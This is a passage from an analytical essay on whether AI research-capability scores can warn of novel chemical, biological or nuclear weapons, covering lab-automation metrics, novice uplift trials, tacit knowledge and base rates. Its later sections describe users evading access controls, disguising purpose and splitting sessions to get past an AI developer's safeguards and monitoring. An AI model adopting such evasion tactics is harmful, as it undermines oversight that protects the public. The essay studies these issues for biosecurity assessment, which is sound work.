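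The checking program in the Ginkgo work tested whether the lab could run an experiment, so it was not a screen of either kind. OpenAI's account mentions no check on the experiment's purpose. The project hardly needed one, since OpenAI was a partner and the protein was harmless. But a harmful experiment could pass a strict technical filter, which is easy to mistake for a safety filter.

When the threat is unspecified, screening customers is more useful than screening orders, because a lab can check a customer without knowing the weapon, whereas an order screen needs a list of dangerous things that can't include a weapon nobody has described. Lab agents make customer screening harder, because a trustworthy customer might submit instructions written by a model without fully understanding them. Labs could ask customers to declare when a model has designed an experiment, and keep records such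 as VERID's videos and logs of the robot's actions so that people can trace what happened.

### What an indicator would record

Assessors could use harmless laboratory work to measure what share of steps an agent completes without human correction, how well it recovers from failed runs, what range of instruments it can handle, and how well it carries out unfamiliar protocols.

A high share of steps without correction can be misleading, because small error rates add up. If each operation has an independent chance *e* of needing human correction, a run of *n* operations finishes unaided with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*:

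| Operations needing correction | Run of 20 operations | Run of 200 | Run of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

An AutoDNA project can involve thousands of operations, so even at one correction per thousand, most projects of that size would need help. Assessors should also report how many designs the checking software rejected before the run, because strict checking could make an error-prone model look reliable.

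If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 in 1,000 operations to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finishing a 2,000-operation run unaided rises from 14% to 82%. Assessors could test this by planting faults, such as a mislabelled container or a badly calibrated dispenser, and recording separately whether the agent notices the fault, finds the cause and fixes it. GPT-5 would have earned credit for noticing the variation in Ginkgo's first round, but not for fixing it.

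Models already do well on written questions about faults. UK AISI found that a model first beat human experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. But these questions indicate that something may be wrong, whereas an agent has to notice a planted fault without being prompted. The models in *GeneBench-Pro* often failed to act even on problems they had noticed.

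The number of instrument types an agent uses is a simple measure, but it is easy to inflate. AutoDNA can operate more than 20 types. GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo also used several, but GPT-5 didn't write the robot protocols for any of them. A fairer count would include only instruments for which the agent itself produced working instructions, and at least one of them should be new to the agent.

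Success on unfamiliar protocols bears most directly on whether an agent could help with novel weapons. Assessors could commission harmless, unpublished procedures and mix them with well-known ones of similar difficulty. An agent that completes 80% of the familiar procedures and 30% of the new ones is mostly repeating what it has learned. Skilled people should do the same work for comparison. Red Queen Bio helped build a robot that could follow a written cloning protocol. One of GPT-5's changes to the protocol improved the robot's results 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold improvement that people measured, but the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as they did. A score based on relative improvement alone would not have shown that weakness.

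Like any research proxy, all four measurements would go up just as much for an agent that makes cheaper medicines.

### Selected demonstrations and borrowed equipment

Such an indicator would be based on few demonstrations, and most of the people who ran them had something to gain. Ginkgo Bioworks used its announcement of the protein result to advertise the improved mixture, which it now sells. OpenAI did not report in either of its two accounts how many other tasks it had considered or tried first. UK AISI has no product to sell, but its published results come mainly from written work, with laboratory checks on selected protocols.

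The tasks also suit robots. Measuring a glowing protein in a standard plate is close to ideal for a machine that moves liquids and measures light. Work that involves animals, awkward solids or months of waiting would be much harder for robots, and success with plates is weak evidence that they could do it. Independent assessors could reduce both problems by choosing the tasks themselves, announcing them in advance and publishing the failures.

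Better tasks would not answer the objection that access to equipment depends on a model's circumstances and not on the model itself. GPT-5's results improved when Ginkgo's staff fixed the solutions, although the model had not become more capable. Assessors could address this by testing every model in the same reference laboratory with the same staff support. Differences between scores would then come from the models, and each score would measure what a model can do if somebody gives it that equipment.

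The number of people who can get such equipment should be measured separately, because it can change while the models stay the same. AutoDNA's code is already public, but the machines are harder to copy. If cloud labs became cheaper or screened their customers less carefully, an old model could become more dangerous without crossing any new capability threshold.

People can also do the lab work instead of robots. In the Red Queen Bio work, scientists carried out every experiment in the main series by hand, and GPT-5 still improved the procedure. A model's low score for running an automated lab is therefore only mildly reassuring when a group has skilled laboratory staff, though it is more reassuring when the group would need machines to do the work.

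## From a result on a computer to something that works

*Physical realization* means turning a design or a result on a computer into an object or process that works in the world. A research proxy based on computer tests can serve as a warning sign of a physical weapon only if skill at computer tasks tends to lead to things that work. In two studies from February 2026, beginners had help from largely the same AI models. The models helped a great deal with problems on a computer in one study but made no clear difference to laboratory work in the other.

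### Beginners at the computer and at the bench

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Ten participants without a science background worked through questions over two months, alternating between several leading models and the ordinary internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

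Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The paper's headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. On three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline, novices with AI also did better than experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, and might have done better with more time.

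AI gave no advantage on one task, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the most important paper on the subject, and suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, much of the AI's value on the other tasks may have come from finding and explaining published work. The evidence is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

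Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before the split, in how to use AI models. The work imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

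Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

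They then pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Other results also suggest a small benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without AI.

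The trial may have been too small to detect an improvement like the one Zhang and colleagues found, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If accuracy starts at 5%, the interval around their odds ratio corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, which barely overlaps the range for a typical laboratory task. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and participants differed and one of the two estimates comes from an unplanned analysis. Still, the models seem to have been less useful for laboratory work.

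Specialists had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. The median guess was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. That is a small group, but people who have done a procedure for years may well forget how hard it is to learn. This is a problem for developers, who rely on such people to judge what a computer score means for laboratory work.

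Neither study covers the people or the models that matter most for novel weapons. Both used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues' participants got access to the newest of these only near the end. Both tested beginners, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns teams with recent PhDs. Anthropic's own trials with experts covered only written work. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial explains why a similar trial with expert teams and new designs would be much harder (METR, 2026). Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

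Even a larger trial with newer models could mislead. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a trial can exaggerate the danger if it supplies equipment that attackers would have to find for themselves, and understate it if participants have much less time and motivation than a real group would. Hong and colleagues gave participants a ready-made laboratory and only eight weeks, so both errors are possible.

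### Where the beginners went wrong

The participants' notebooks and chat records show that beginners' lack of practice at the bench only partly explains the poor results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the DNA assembly task for SecureBio and the think tank RAND. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, both of which they could do at a computer. By the trial's original count, 56 people with AI had asked for the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method. The 12 who succeeded are 41% of that group, so the 21% rate makes the bench work look harder than it was.

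Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not have fixed. Some of them might have failed even with the right choice. Those who chose well were perhaps better at everything, so 41% is probably too optimistic for the group as a whole. But the models clearly gave a lot of bad advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

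The results for growing cells also count against the simple explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI managed it, even though they had no mentor.

This gives some support to a research proxy based on computer tests. More people would presumably succeed in the laboratory if a model stopped giving them bad advice, even if it taught them nothing about handling the equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, but they did not run a new trial, so nobody knows how much the better advice would help. Parry and colleagues' forecasters made their predictions after seeing the 2025 results but before the reanalysis came out. They expected 7% success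 with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### How often new designs work

Both studies with beginners were about established biology. A novel weapon would start as an untried design, and legitimate science gives some idea of how often such designs work.

In the bacteriophage work that CSIS describes, for example, researchers tested nearly 300 designs, and about one in 18 worked. That rate leaves out the thousands of designs they generated but never made, and it depends on having experts to choose which ones to make.

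A success rate of one in 18 may be enough when each try is cheap and the result is easy to see. If every design has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in 18, a team needs 13 tries for a better than even chance of at least one success, and 41 tries for a 90% chance.

In materials science, the conversion rate itself is in dispute. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or 71%. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, many of the products were disordered versions of known compounds.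 The success rate for new materials could therefore be anywhere from zero to 71%. A-Lab's software had identified the products automatically, which is a good reason to have outsiders check any such rate.

Drugs take much longer to test. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the candidates that had completed each stage of human trials by the end of 2023. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, better than the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, which gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry average. The numbers are small, and these candidates had already passed laboratory and animal tests. But the results fit the idea that computers are better at predicting a molecule's own properties than its effect on a disease.

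These rates can't be used to forecast success with weapons, because the teams had money, legal supplies and colleagues to discuss failures with, and a group working in secret would lack some of that. The rates do suggest that a computer design is most useful when the next physical test is quick and hard to misread. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, quotes Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, who doubts that biologists will ever be able to do without laboratory experiments. Her company sells laboratory work, but the results so far support her view.

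### The argument from tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Scholars of weapons programmes have argued for decades that it is a major reason a good design does not quickly become a weapon.

The best-known version of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapon designers. The designers had powerful computer programs, but the programs simplified the physics, and judging when to trust them took experience comparing their predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that the countries that followed the United States generally took about as long as the original American project or longer, even though they had more information to work from and the Soviet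 Union had stolen documents as well. If documents contained everything that mattered, the later programmes should have been much quicker. However, most of these countries also had less money and industry than wartime America, which would have slowed them down anyway. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the skill could partly die out with the last designers.

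Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), with more attention to how the programmes were organised. One Soviet plant received another site's written procedures but still needed years of work and help from people who had used them. Local conditions differ, so a procedure that works in one laboratory often needs changes in the next. Some knowledge is also spread across a group, with each member knowing only part of the process. Secrecy makes this worse, because teams kept apart for security can't learn from one another.

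An American experiment tested only the design of a nuclear weapon, not its construction. Between 1964 and 1967, the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore asked a few physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience to design one from public information. It called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might try to develop a weapon. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's specialists worked out what the result would have been. The laboratory judged the final design credible, but the physicists did not build any of it.

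This experiment can be used to support either side of the argument. A few able newcomers did the design work sixty years ago without AI, so design was probably never the main obstacle to a basic nuclear weapon. A test of design ability would have flagged people who had no materials, factory or test site. But the experiment can't show how hard the physicists would have found it to build the weapon, because they never tried. They also used the specialists' answers in place of physical experiments that a real programme would have needed.

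Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the argument to AI and biology. Olvera argues that people learn laboratory work, like plumbing or surgery, by watching someone more experienced, and that even moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette takes a lot of practice. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this to some extent, since so few participants passed the pipetting test at first that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day.

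### How AI might get round the barrier

The term tacit knowledge covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arrange them roughly like this:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
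| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, which many people have. American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners, so their argument is strongest for known threats. With a novel weapon, nobody would have documented the usual failures, and a team would depend much more on the last two skills in the table.

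AI might supply some of that judgement. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks that language models and open-source biological tools can help replace knowledge that used to take decades of experience. A beginner can also photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what went wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 60% of the people with AI uploaded images. But those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. For manual skills, watching someone else do the work may still be the best substitute for a teacher.

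Models from 2026 still struggle to match the judgement of an experienced scientist. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, asked AI agents what they would do next, and graded the answers against what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test is small, each agent tried each task once, and another decision might sometimes have been as good as the laboratory's. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a larger test of 100 tasks in interpreting raw data, because the charts and images in earlier tests may be tidier than what scientists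 see every day.

If the result with hints holds up, an expert who knows what to ask would get much more from these models than a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could also use AI to work in neighbouring fields they don't know well. Both possibilities make the lack of trials with experts more important.

Automation could remove the need for some manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks that laboratories such as AutoDNA reduce the practical expertise their users need, but notes that people still built that laboratory and interpreted some of its results. The laboratory's staff now need the skill instead of its customers, so the barrier depends partly on which customers the staff accept.

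Some weapons may also take less skill to make than people assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is a fair warning against relying on the need for tacit knowledge as protection. But it is a single case, known because it succeeded, and it involved an existing kind of weapon.

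### Measuring the link

Assessors could measure how well computer scores predict laboratory results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that a safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks before using it to predict performance on a dangerous one. Its example of a passing mark is that the safe task explains more than a quarter of the variation in new data (*R*² > 0.25). This is a low bar, because at exactly 0.25 the typical error is still 87% (√0.75) of what it would be if the assessor ignored the safe task and always guessed the average.

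They would also like to predict uplift for each new model from its benchmark scores, using a weighted sum:

uplift = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *βₙBₙ*

Here each *B* is a benchmark score, and past trials with people determine the weights. But a trial gives only one value of uplift for each model or set of models it compares, and a reliable formula needs many more values than it has weights. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and gave one value. METR suggests running a trial about every six months and testing several models together to save money. If each trial still gave only one value, ten values would take about five years to collect, and by then the early ones would describe very old models.

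Karnofsky proposed a more direct check, which he called a limit eval, in which a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Assessors can't match a task's difficulty to that of an unspecified threat, but they could use a series of safe projects that need more and more physical work, and record the point at which the model's help stops making a difference.

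### How much weight to give the signal

A computational score should count most for weapons that are software. The design is the finished product, its makers can test it on a computer, and copying it costs almost nothing. Karnofsky pictured future AI as much like a remote worker who can write code and make plans but can't do tasks that require physical presence. Such a worker could do nearly everything needed to develop a cyberweapon. A high score still doesn't prove danger, because getting access to a well-defended target can be difficult.

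The score should count almost as much for a physical weapon that people could make with ordinary skills and equipment. The DNA assembly task suggests that bad advice can stop beginners before their lack of manual skill does, and better models would remove that obstacle. Nobody can know in advance whether an unspecified threat would be this simple to make, which is a reason to take a high score seriously even in a field where the known weapons are hard to make.

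The score should count for less when a new biological or chemical agent would need long development. Many designs would fail, understanding each failure would take judgement, and computers may be especially poor at predicting effects on the human body. The drug trials are only a loose guide to this, since a drug has to help patients without harming them. Assessors would also need laboratory scores and should consider who might use the model. An experienced team already has the bench skills that beginners lack, so good ideas could help it much more.

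The score should count least for weapons that need rare materials, large plants, many specialists and years of testing. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since the physicists at Livermore produced a credible design but were still far from having a bomb. A government that already has the plants and test sites is an exception, because it might lack only a better design.

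## Telling dangerous progress from beneficial research

The main objection to using research scores as a warning sign is that they measure danger and benefit with one number, since designing a weapon takes largely the same skills as designing a medicine. A high score may be a good guide to what someone could make with a model, but it doesn't show what they want to make.

### The same skills with a different goal

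Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone could use the knowledge behind gene therapy to engineer pathogens. They also cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who changed the goal of a drug-design model so that it designed toxic molecules, without making the model more capable.

Some medical research even needs the dangerous material itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply.

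The Belfer Center attributes the risk to a combination of leading AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. Each is useful on its own, and there is no single dangerous component to remove.

Better tests would not answer the objection that general research scores fail to separate dangerous progress from beneficial research. Suppose one team spends a year improving a model for cancer research, while another spends a year improving a copy of it for a secret weapons programme. If both models gain 20 points on a research test, the proxy records the same change. A more accurate test would only confirm that the gains were equal, and a threshold high enough to exclude the cancer research would also exclude the weapons work.

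Tests aimed at novel weapons also have trouble telling dangerous progress from beneficial research. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's CB-2 assessment focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. A model that can do this would also be useful to a drug company.

The two sets of skills don't overlap completely, though. A medicine has to help patients without harming them, and causing harm is usually easier. A proxy that counted only successful medicines might therefore trigger a warning too late. The overlap is probably greatest in early work, such as reading the literature, planning experiments and analysing data, and most existing tests measure those skills.

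### The cost of guarding against every use

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that the overlap between dangerous and beneficial research limits what it can do about novel weapons. It said that safeguards covering every relevant use of its models "could have serious costs to society", because they could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. Anthropic did not know whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would pass a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. It did not estimate the costs or benefits, so it left open whether such safeguards would do more harm than good.

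The concession is in some tension with Anthropic's recommendations for the industry in the same report. Anthropic says there that once a model reaches the novel-weapons threshold, its developer should be able to argue strongly that the model won't make a catastrophe of this kind significantly more likely. Anthropic was therefore recommending a standard without knowing whether meeting it would be worthwhile.

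Later that year, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, and blocked it from answering almost all biology questions, although it had not found that any of its models reached CB-2. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, passed those questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate many legitimate users, but thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

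In August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic expected the change to help students, healthcare professionals, and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is the drop in rerouted requests and doesn't measure how much research is still lost. The 15% still rerouted could include much of the most valuable scientific work.

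The new classifier was better at separating plainly harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve beneficial or harmful ends. It blocked dual-use questions without trying to separate good research from bad. Anthropic plans to make that distinction by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that will give life-science professionals access to its strongest models. The programme had just enrolled its first participants, and other biology and chemistry researchers were limited to the weaker Opus models for the time being.

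### A field score above the trend

One way to make a broad score more specific is to look for models that are unusually good in one field. Because a common factor links scores in different fields, assessors can predict a model's score in one field from its general score and calculate what is left over:

deviation = observed field score − predicted field score

Suppose a line fitted to earlier models predicts a biology score of 50 + 10.5 × *g*, where *g* is the general score, and has never been wrong by more than 10 points. Two new models, with invented scores, then take the test:

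| Model | General score *g* | Predicted biology score | Observed biology score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| G | 2 | 71 | 71 | 0 |

Model F stands out, perhaps because its developer trained it on far more biology than usual. That is useful to know, and the general score alone would not have revealed it. But Model G, which is slightly better at biology, is not flagged because it is also much better at everything else. Subtracting the prediction removes the biology ability that comes with general improvement, which is what a research proxy is supposed to detect. Assessors would therefore have to watch both the deviation and the ordinary score.

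The signal could also disappear if all developers make the same change at once. For example, if they all add biology data in the same year, a line fitted to the new models will move up with them, and none will stand out. Assessors could keep comparing new models with a fixed group of older ones, but the older models would soon be much weaker than the new ones.

Even a large deviation does not distinguish harmful biology from beneficial biology, because it only sets biology apart from other subjects. A company that trains a model to discover drugs would hope to see a large deviation. Assessors can use the deviation to decide where to look, but they would still have to find out why the developer specialized the model and who can use it.

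To use this method, assessors need a test in the field, a general score that excludes that field, and results from many other models. They therefore have to choose the field. That is much easier than naming a weapon, and they could follow a dozen fields without having any weapon in mind. But they would miss a threat from a field nobody had chosen, and could miss one that came from combining two fields in which the model was only as good as expected.

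### Skills that mostly serve harm

Assessors could instead test skills that weapons projects need but medical projects rarely do, such as hiding the purpose of an order from a supplier. This test would be useful even when the weapon is unknown, because most secret projects would need to hide what they were doing.

However, such skills can be hard to distinguish from office work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based user who bought goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user had Claude look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, in a scheme that concealed the real buyers and avoided European trade controls. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because each request looked ordinary by itself. A test made up of such requests would mostly measure how well a model handles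 purchasing, and would not show whether it could invent a weapon.

Scientific skills that serve only harm are hard to find, as vaccines and captopril show. People working on defences also need many of the skills that seem harmful. For example, someone improving a DNA company's checks on its orders has to know how a customer might get round them.

Testing a harmful scientific skill safely is also difficult. Assessors have to replace the dangerous organism or chemical with a harmless one, as SecureBio did in the creative biology questions that Anthropic used in February, but this removes much of what made the skill harmful. A high score then mainly shows that the model is good at biological engineering, and assessors still have to determine whether that skill signals dangerous progress or beneficial research.

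Evaluators also have to think of a skill before they can test it, and a new kind of weapon might depend on a skill that nobody had connected with weapons. Scores by field have a similar weakness. A research proxy was appealing because nobody had to know in advance where the danger would come from, and both of these methods lose part of that advantage.

### What people do with a model

A *usage signal* is a pattern in people's requests, accounts or orders that suggests what they are trying to do. It is the most direct way to distinguish work on a weapon from work on a medicine, because it is evidence of the person's goal. It can also help when nobody knows which weapon to look for, since people who hide their purpose may attract attention whatever they are making.

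Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic stopped users whose biology work it thought could support weapons development, and it published five cases. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the cases included possible gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The users had evaded regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their work.

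Evading access controls and concealing the nature of one's work are reasonable grounds for suspicion but weak proof of a harmful goal. A scientist in a country where the AI is blocked might evade the controls just to get a better research assistant. If filters stop harmless biology as well as dangerous biology, some honest researchers may also learn to describe their work misleadingly, which could make concealment a less useful signal.

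The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names, their countries and the biological agents involved, partly because it was not sure what the researchers wanted. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports the company's explanation that work on a new vaccine could look a lot like work on a weapon. If Anthropic could not determine the researchers' intent from records of what they had asked, no one could determine it from a capability score.

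The goal is clearer in several of the conventional weapons cases Anthropic describes, but those cases also show how easily users can hide it. A group in northern Yemen developing guided weapons divided its work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for armed drones. Eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who checked one at random would probably have seen nothing suspicious.

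To find such projects, a developer has to connect sessions and accounts over months, which means examining much innocent people's work. It can only do this for models it runs. A China-based user working on electronic warfare ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude, and no AI company could monitor what happened there. AI companies would also be unable to monitor the use of a stolen model.

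Safeguards can also be missing where a developer thinks it has them. According to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform, people used Anthropic's models without the required biological safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

Nobody can estimate from Anthropic's published cases what share of misuse this kind of monitoring finds, because the cases leave out misuse that people successfully concealed. Usage signals also record only what people have tried to do, which may be much less than the model could do for them. They can't show before release that a new model is dangerous, so they could supplement a capability test but not replace it.

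Laboratories could screen their orders for a similar signal. Tomašev and colleagues propose that before a cloud lab makes a requested design, a separate AI system should predict what the design would do. Unlike a list of known dangerous sequences, such a system might recognize an unfamiliar threat. The researchers accept that someone could alter a design to fool the system, or make it on equipment that nobody screens. The system would also have to predict effects on the human body, which computers still do poorly.

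### Gains in offence and defence

Research ability also helps people protect themselves, so another approach is to compare how much a model helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. If it helped defenders more, rapid progress in research might be reassuring.

Anthropic finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks for chemical and biological weapons, which it contrasts with cyberattacks. One likely reason for the difference is that a software developer can find a flaw with the same skills as an attacker, fix it, and copy the fix to millions of computers. A vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before anyone can use it.

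Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that wide access to capable AI could speed up the discovery of countermeasures, and that restricting access concentrates power. But they think that for biological risks, the balance between offence and defence may not favour openness. Neither they nor Anthropic offers a measurement of that balance.

Equally good research tools may not have equal effects. Total damage is the number of attacks multiplied by the damage from each. If AI doubles the number of attacks and halves the damage from each, the total stays the same (2 × 0.5 = 1). But if slow trials and manufacturing limit the reduction in damage to 10%, the total rises by 80% (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). These numbers are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones, because such attacks are too rare to provide much data.

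For an unspecified threat, assessors can't measure progress on a specific vaccine or antidote, but they could measure progress on defences that work against many threats, such as cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. However, installing better ventilation in millions of buildings depends much more on money and politics than on research ability. A model could therefore speed up research for both attackers and defenders while giving much practical benefit only to attackers.

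A model could make the world safer on balance and still give one group the help it needed to make a new weapon. Even a good measurement of the balance between benefit and harm would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model, and to whom, than for assessing whether it is dangerous.

### Whether a warning has to separate them

Supporters of research proxies can accept all of these difficulties and reply that a proxy may only need to show when assessors should examine a model more closely, which doesn't require separating beneficial research from dangerous research. If a warning leads only to closer examination, a vaccine researcher loses nothing. These difficulties are a much stronger objection when a developer responds by blocking research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

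This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the alarm also has to change what assessors do. Anthropic already examines each new leading model for CB-2, so if every such model sets off the alarm, it doesn't help assessors decide when to examine one. It could still help them decide how thorough to be, for example by justifying longer trials with more experts when research scores rise unusually fast.

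When assessors look more closely, they also have to find something the broad score missed. So far they have, since the experts who worked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 found the models' strategic judgement weak. But that weakness limits drug discovery as much as weapons development. It reassured Anthropic because the models weren't yet good enough scientists, not because anyone could tell dangerous science from beneficial science. If future models overcome it, a closer look at their research ability will no longer be reassuring, and assessors will need evidence about who can use the model, for what, and with which materials and equipment.

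## False alarms and base rates

Even if an alarm only leads to a closer look, each false alarm takes time and effort to investigate. How often false alarms happen depends on how good the test is and how rare dangerous models are. General research capability is a proxy and not an especially good test, but even a good test will flag mostly harmless models if dangerous ones are very rare.

### What a flag is worth

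A test's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of dangerous models that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless models that it flags. Assessors want to know the *positive predictive value*, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. This depends on *s*, *f* and the base rate, *p*.

Out of all the models tested, a share *p* is dangerous, and the test flags a fraction *s* of those, which makes *sp*. The remaining 1 − *p* are harmless, and the test flags a fraction *f* of those, which makes *f*(1 − *p*). The dangerous share of everything flagged is therefore:

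positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a research proxy has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6. Both values are invented, but the second has to be high, because most leading models are good at research and presumably most of them are harmless. If 1% of models are dangerous, then 1,000 models include 10 dangerous ones, of which the test flags 9, and 990 harmless ones, of which it flags 594. Only 9 of the 603 flagged models are dangerous, or 1.5%. Other base rates give these results:

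| Base rate | Probability of danger if flagged | Probability of danger if not flagged |
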